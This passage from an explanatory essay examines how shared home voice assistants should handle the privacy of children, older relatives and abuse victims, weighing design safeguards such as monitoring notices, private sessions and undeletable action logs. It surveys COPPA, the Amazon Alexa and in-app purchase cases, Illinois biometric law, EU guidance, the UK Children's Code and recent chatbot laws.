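*On the Principle of Accountability* (Urquhart and Chen, 2020) describes a similar hypothetical case. A grandfather living with his adult children suspects them of monitoring his diet, and he formally asks his daughter what the smart fridge has recorded about him. There is much less research on older people whose relatives control their devices than on parents and teenagers.

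The principle of evolving capacities, which gives children more say as they mature, should not simply be applied in reverse to older people. A guardian has authority over a child until the child can decide, but an older person already has the right to decide and keeps it unless there is good reason to think she no longer can. Forgetting to take a tablet is not a good enough reason. A person may also be more capable in some matters than in others. The grandmother, for example, may manage her medicines well but be easily deceived by a fraudulent caller.

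Ana's authority here should come from her mother's agreement. If her mother wants Ana to know about missed tablets, the assistant can send Ana those reports and nothing else. Her mother should be able to cancel them by speaking to the assistant, without opening Ana's app. The assistant should let her mother buy wine with her own money, even if Ana disapproves. It can warn her mother about a suspicious payment and suggest a delay, but it should not automatically send her mother's bank details to Ana, because relatives sometimes steal.

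If the grandmother later becomes unable to make some decisions, someone else may need to make them for her. The assistant shouldn't diagnose that inability from confused speech or accept Ana's word for it. It should require proof of legal authority before giving Ana control over her mother's money or privacy, and limit that control to what the authority covers.

### Five safeguards and their risks

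Designers could limit the account holder's power in several ways. Each would help some people and could endanger others.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Whom it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Visible notice of monitoring | Anyone who doesn't know that another person is reading their history or watching a camera | A victim, if her partner gets a notice when she checks what he has done |
| Joint control by two adults | A partner whom the account holder could otherwise lock out | A victim who needs her abuser's approval to remove him |
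| Private sessions | Mia, or a partner looking for help | Leo, if a private session also turns off his filter |
| Logs nobody can delete | A victim whose partner denies what he did | Mia, whose questions would stay on record |
| A fixed minimum of help | Anyone in danger, whoever controls the account | A caller whose partner overhears or finds a record of the call |

A notice of monitoring should appear on the device itself, and could be a plain message such as "Ana can read this history". *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) points out that most smart home devices have no interface of their own, so a partner without the app can't see how they work. But knowing about surveillance doesn't let a frightened person stop it. Notices also shouldn't go equally to both people. If Ben has been watching Ana through a camera, she should be able to see the record of his viewing without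 the system telling him that she looked.

When two adults share control of the assistant, it should get agreement from both before increasing surveillance of either, but either should be able to stop the surveillance alone. A woman could then turn off a camera in her bedroom without her husband's consent. An abusive husband could still force her to approve the camera, and the record would then wrongly suggest she had wanted it. The rule needs an exception for children's settings, because either parent could otherwise remove a protection that a child needs. It also can't apply in a home with only one adult.

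Private sessions should keep conversations out of the shared history but still enforce age limits. They should also leave no record that a session took place, since a controlling partner might demand to know why someone spent twenty minutes in private. A phone is usually a better place for these sessions than a kitchen speaker, unless the partner also checks the phone.

The argument for permanent logs is that they could counter gaslighting, in which an abuser makes someone doubt their own memory. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* reports that abusers delete device histories for this purpose, and suggests it would help if they couldn't change them without their partner's knowledge. That requires a record only of what people did to the home, such as turning off the heating or watching a camera, and not of what they said. The assistant could therefore protect records of actions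 from deletion while letting Mia erase her questions. Records of actions can still reveal when someone leaves the house, so they should expire after a set period, and each person should control who sees their own movements.

The assistant should offer a minimum of help that no setting can remove, and the list should be short enough for most parents to accept. It could include emergency calls, helpline numbers, urgent health information and an honest answer to the question "Who can see what I say?" A longer list would give the manufacturer more influence over how people raise their children. The assistant should not save the use of these functions in the household's history. The person in charge can still unplug the speaker, so the assistant should also tell people how to get the same help from a phone, a school or a neighbour.

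## What does the law require of an assistant that hears adults and children?

The law controls some of what an assistant may do with a child's voice, a visitor's voice and a parent's payment card. The rules depend on what the device does and where the family lives. Ana's family lives in Britain, and would have somewhat different rights in Chicago or Brussels.

### Recording a child's voice

The main US rule comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote the rule and amended it in 2025. The August 2026 text in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* requires a company to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information, including voice recordings, from a child under 13. The rule covers services aimed at children and any other service whose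 operator actually knows it is collecting information from a child. An operator that has a profile with Leo's date of birth has that knowledge. Mia is 15, so the rule doesn't protect her or give Ana a right to her recordings.

The company must make a reasonable effort to check that the person who consents is a parent. For instance, it can take a card payment that notifies the main account holder, hold a video call, check an identity document, or set a quiz that a child of 12 or younger in the household could not reasonably be expected to pass. Mia might well pass the quiz and consent on Leo's behalf.

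A parent can later review what the company collected, have it deleted and refuse any further collection. The company has to check that whoever asks is a parent, so the babysitter can't demand Leo's recordings.

Short voice commands have their own exception to the parental consent requirement. In a 2017 policy statement, the FTC said it would not act against companies that used a child's recording only in place of typed words and then deleted it. The 2025 amendments made this part of the rule. A company needs no consent if it collects the recording and no other personal information, uses it only to answer the child's request, shares it with nobody and deletes it immediately afterwards. The exception covers Leo asking for a song, but not an assistant that keeps the recording for a history his parents can read or uses it to improve speech recognition.

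Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments, which the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains. They must now publish a policy on how long they keep children's information, and may not keep it indefinitely. They also need separate consent to disclose the information to third parties, unless the service depends on the disclosure. Disclosing it to train AI requires this separate consent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*.

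The amendments also added voiceprints to the list of personal information. The FTC first proposed covering all "data derived from voice data", but dropped the phrase after companies objected that some of this data can't identify anyone. The final wording covers biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise a person, even if the company never uses them that way.

Some companies wanted an exception for biometric data that they delete promptly, for example after checking a user's age. The FTC refused, partly because even brief storage exposes the data to theft, and partly because people can't change their biometrics the way they can change a password. The second reason is weaker for young children's voices, which change so much in a year that recognition systems often fail to identify them. But a stolen recording could still embarrass Leo long after his voice has stopped matching the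 voiceprint.

### The US case against Amazon

In May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over recordings it kept from Alexa users. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that Alexa saved children's recordings and transcripts forever by default, even if a child had stopped using the device years earlier. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles.

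The government also alleged that until mid-2019, deleting a recording removed the transcript from the parent's screen, but Amazon kept a copy and could use it to improve its products. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for it.

Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, to let parents review them and to improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that the other two purposes don't require keeping recordings forever. By that reasoning, a company may keep a history for Ana to check, but should eventually delete it.

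Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. That is about $31 for each child with a profile, or roughly 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue at the annual figure in the complaint. The deletion requirements probably matter more. In July 2023, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* required Amazon to find child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months, then delete the child's information within 90 days unless the parent asked to keep it or the child started using the profile again.

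The order also bars Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve its products, but lets it keep using anything it built before the deletion. So if Ana has Leo's recordings erased, a speech model already trained on them is unaffected. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the court never decided whether they were true.

### Recognising a voice

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company to explain in writing, before it collects a voiceprint, why it is collecting it and how long it will keep it. The company must also first get a written release, which can be an electronic signature, from the person or their "legally authorized representative". The grandmother would sign for herself, and a parent would presumably sign for Leo. The company must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three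 years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

People can sue under the Act without waiting for a regulator. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. Since a 2024 change, collecting the same person's voiceprint repeatedly by the same method counts as one violation. A company that negligently and unlawfully compared a visitor's voice forty times would therefore owe $1,000 rather than $40,000.

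In the EU, a company that uses someone's voice to identify them is processing biometric data and normally needs their explicit consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued guidelines on voice assistants in 2021. As Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants* summarises them, only registered users can give this consent, and for anyone else the assistant should only carry out commands. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen (2021), the draft also called for an equivalent service for people who don't want a voiceprint, and for voiceprints to stay on the user's own device. The guidelines interpret the law but are not law themselves. Britain kept the same basic rule on biometric data when it left the EU.

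These rules are hard to apply to a device that hears visitors. Suppose Leo's friend, who has no voice profile, asks the display for a song. The display can find out that he isn't enrolled only by turning his voice into an embedding and comparing it with the family's profiles, which is the processing that needs consent. *Comments to the EDPB Guidelines 02/2021*, a reply to the European Data Protection Board's consultation, raised a similar problem and argued that assistants should analyse voices biometrically only when this is explicitly required.

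| Where the friend is | Playing his song | Comparing his voice with the family's profiles |
|---|---|---|
| United States, under COPPA | Needs no consent if the company meets the conditions for short commands | Probably needs his own parent's consent, if the company knows he is a child |
| Illinois, in addition | The Act covers voiceprints, not ordinary recordings | Needs a written release, if the comparison captures a voiceprint |
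| EU | The assistant may carry out the command | Needs explicit consent, which an unregistered visitor can't give under the guidelines |

The "if" matters in two of those cells. Neither COPPA nor the Illinois Act defines a voiceprint, and a company could argue that an embedding doesn't count if it exists for a fraction of a second and matches nobody. The FTC weakened that argument for children in the United States when it refused to exempt promptly deleted biometrics. A company might also say it didn't know that the friend was a child. That claim would be harder to defend if its software had just estimated his age as eight, so the rule gives companies a reason not to check users' ages.

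Ana's consent alone doesn't solve the problem. JD Supra's *From the Mouths of Babes*, which analyzes the 2017 policy, points out that a parent who sets up a connected toy has no authority to consent for other children who come to play. It adds that the policy made no exception for recordings used to tell voices apart.

Protecting the friend also conflicts with his privacy, because Google's guest filter requires the display to analyse his voice to discover that he is a guest. A display could give him suitable answers without this analysis by filtering everyone's answers until an enrolled adult asks to be recognised. It could also send purchase requests to a parent's phone. Ben would then have to identify himself before asking about a murder trial, which seems a minor inconvenience.

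### Who pays when a child buys something

The most useful US ruling on children's purchases also involves Amazon. Its app store sold games aimed at children, who could spend real money on virtual items while playing. The FTC sued in 2014, and in April 2016 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had unfairly billed account holders for charges they had not knowingly approved.

A business practice is unfair under US law if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh the injury. According to the FTC, the judge rejected Amazon's defence on each point. Amazon said customers had suffered no injury because it gave generous refunds, but the judge found that many parents never noticed the charges, and those who did had to spend time getting their money back. Amazon also argued that a reasonable customer would have seen the risk, but the judge replied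 that most people didn't know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, especially in apps labelled "free". Finally, Amazon claimed that customers liked buying without interruptions, but the judge found that a clear request for approval need not spoil that experience.

In 2012 Amazon began asking for a password, but only for charges of $20 or more, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon Must Pay for Billing Children*. Hunton's *Judge Rules That Amazon Unfairly Billed Parents for Their Kids' In-App Purchases* (2016) reports that the judge refused a permanent injunction because he saw no real danger that Amazon would repeat the practice. The case ended when Amazon agreed to refund up to $70 million, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Apple had settled similar claims for $32.5 million, and Google for up to $19 million.

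If Leo uses the speaker to buy a game level with Ana's card, the ruling gives her a good argument for a refund. His saying that she agreed does not count as her consent. Amazon could answer that she left voice purchasing on when she could have turned it off. This defence is stronger than it was in 2016 because more people now know that a speaker can place orders. But a default setting that Ana never looked at is still poor evidence that she approved a particular charge. Requiring her approval on her phone would settle whether she consented before anyone paid.

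British guidance is similar. In 2014 the Office of Fair Trading, then the consumer regulator, told games companies not to take a payment unless the account holder had given express, informed consent.

An adult's purchase is harder to classify. The 2016 ruling was not limited to children. It covered "all in-app charges made by account users without express, informed authorization", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Judge says Amazon must refund parents for in-app purchases made by children*. But if Ben books a holiday on Ana's card, the company may reasonably think that she lets him use it. Whether she does depends on the arrangements in their marriage as much as on the software.

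### Telling a child that a parent is watching

The UK's Children's Code specifically addresses monitoring. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, has expected companies to follow it since September 2021. The Code covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, so it protects Mia as well as Leo. The regulator and the courts must take the Code into account, although breaking it is not in itself an offence.

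Under the Code, a company that offers parental controls should explain them to the child in terms suited to the child's age. If a parent can monitor the child's activity or location, the child should see an obvious sign while this is happening, such as a lit icon. This is easy to add to a live camera but fits a speaker's history less well, because Ana may read Mia's questions days after she asked them. A permanent notice on the display would come closer to the Code's purpose. The Code doesn't require Mia's agreement or limit how much Ana may read, although the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child supports giving teenagers more privacy as they mature.

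The Code also has a standard for connected toys and devices, which specifically mentions home speakers used by several members of a household. Such a device should be suitable for all children by default, and adults can then have their own profiles. This standard would protect Leo's friend, who has no profile and whose parents have never seen the settings. Google's guest filter comes fairly close to meeting it. Amazon's devices use their ordinary settings for a voice they don't recognise, which looks harder to reconcile with the standard unless someone has turned on Kids Mode.

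### Laws on chatbots and minors

Newer US laws target chatbots that act as companions, and most home assistants are borderline cases. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

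As signed, the law exempts a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice-activated assistant, but only if it doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce answers likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that only sets timers is clearly exempt, but one that remembers Mia's quarrel with a friend and asks about it the next day may not be. Manufacturers are adding this kind of memory, so a software update could bring an existing speaker under the law.

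New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages. It applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law would not cover an assistant that only answers questions.

### When "the parent" is two people

COPPA requires consent from "a parent", which includes a legal guardian, but has no procedure for two parents who disagree. If Ana agrees to let a company record Leo and Ben refuses, both are using a right that COPPA gives parents, and they can repeat the disagreement the next day.

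The order against Amazon also doesn't mention disputes between parents. It requires Amazon to keep an unused profile if "the Parent" asks, and to delete a child's information if the child's parent asks. Suppose Ana wants to keep Leo's old recordings for sentimental reasons and Ben wants them gone. On a literal reading, Ben wins, because Ana's request only stops the automatic deletion of unused profiles.

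This matters most when a parent is dangerous. If Leo tells the assistant that his father hit him, and the company keeps the recording, COPPA gives the father a right to review it. The rule contains no explicit exception for a parent the child has accused. A company may collect a child's name and contact details to protect the child's safety, but it must then make reasonable efforts to notify a parent. If the company deleted the recording at once, the father would have nothing to review.

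British family law is clearer about who may act for a child. Under the Children Act 1989, each person with parental responsibility can usually act alone, and a court can settle specific disputes. A company can therefore generally rely on Ana's consent without asking Ben. The Act also lets someone who is temporarily caring for a child, such as the babysitter, do what is reasonable to protect the child's welfare. That would support her request to lock Leo's tablet at bedtime, but probably not a request to read his history.

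Adults who share a device have rights over their own information wherever the EU or UK rules apply. Ben can ask the company for a copy of his recordings even though the account is Ana's. But if he never enrolled his voice, the company may be unable to find his recordings without analysing everyone else's.
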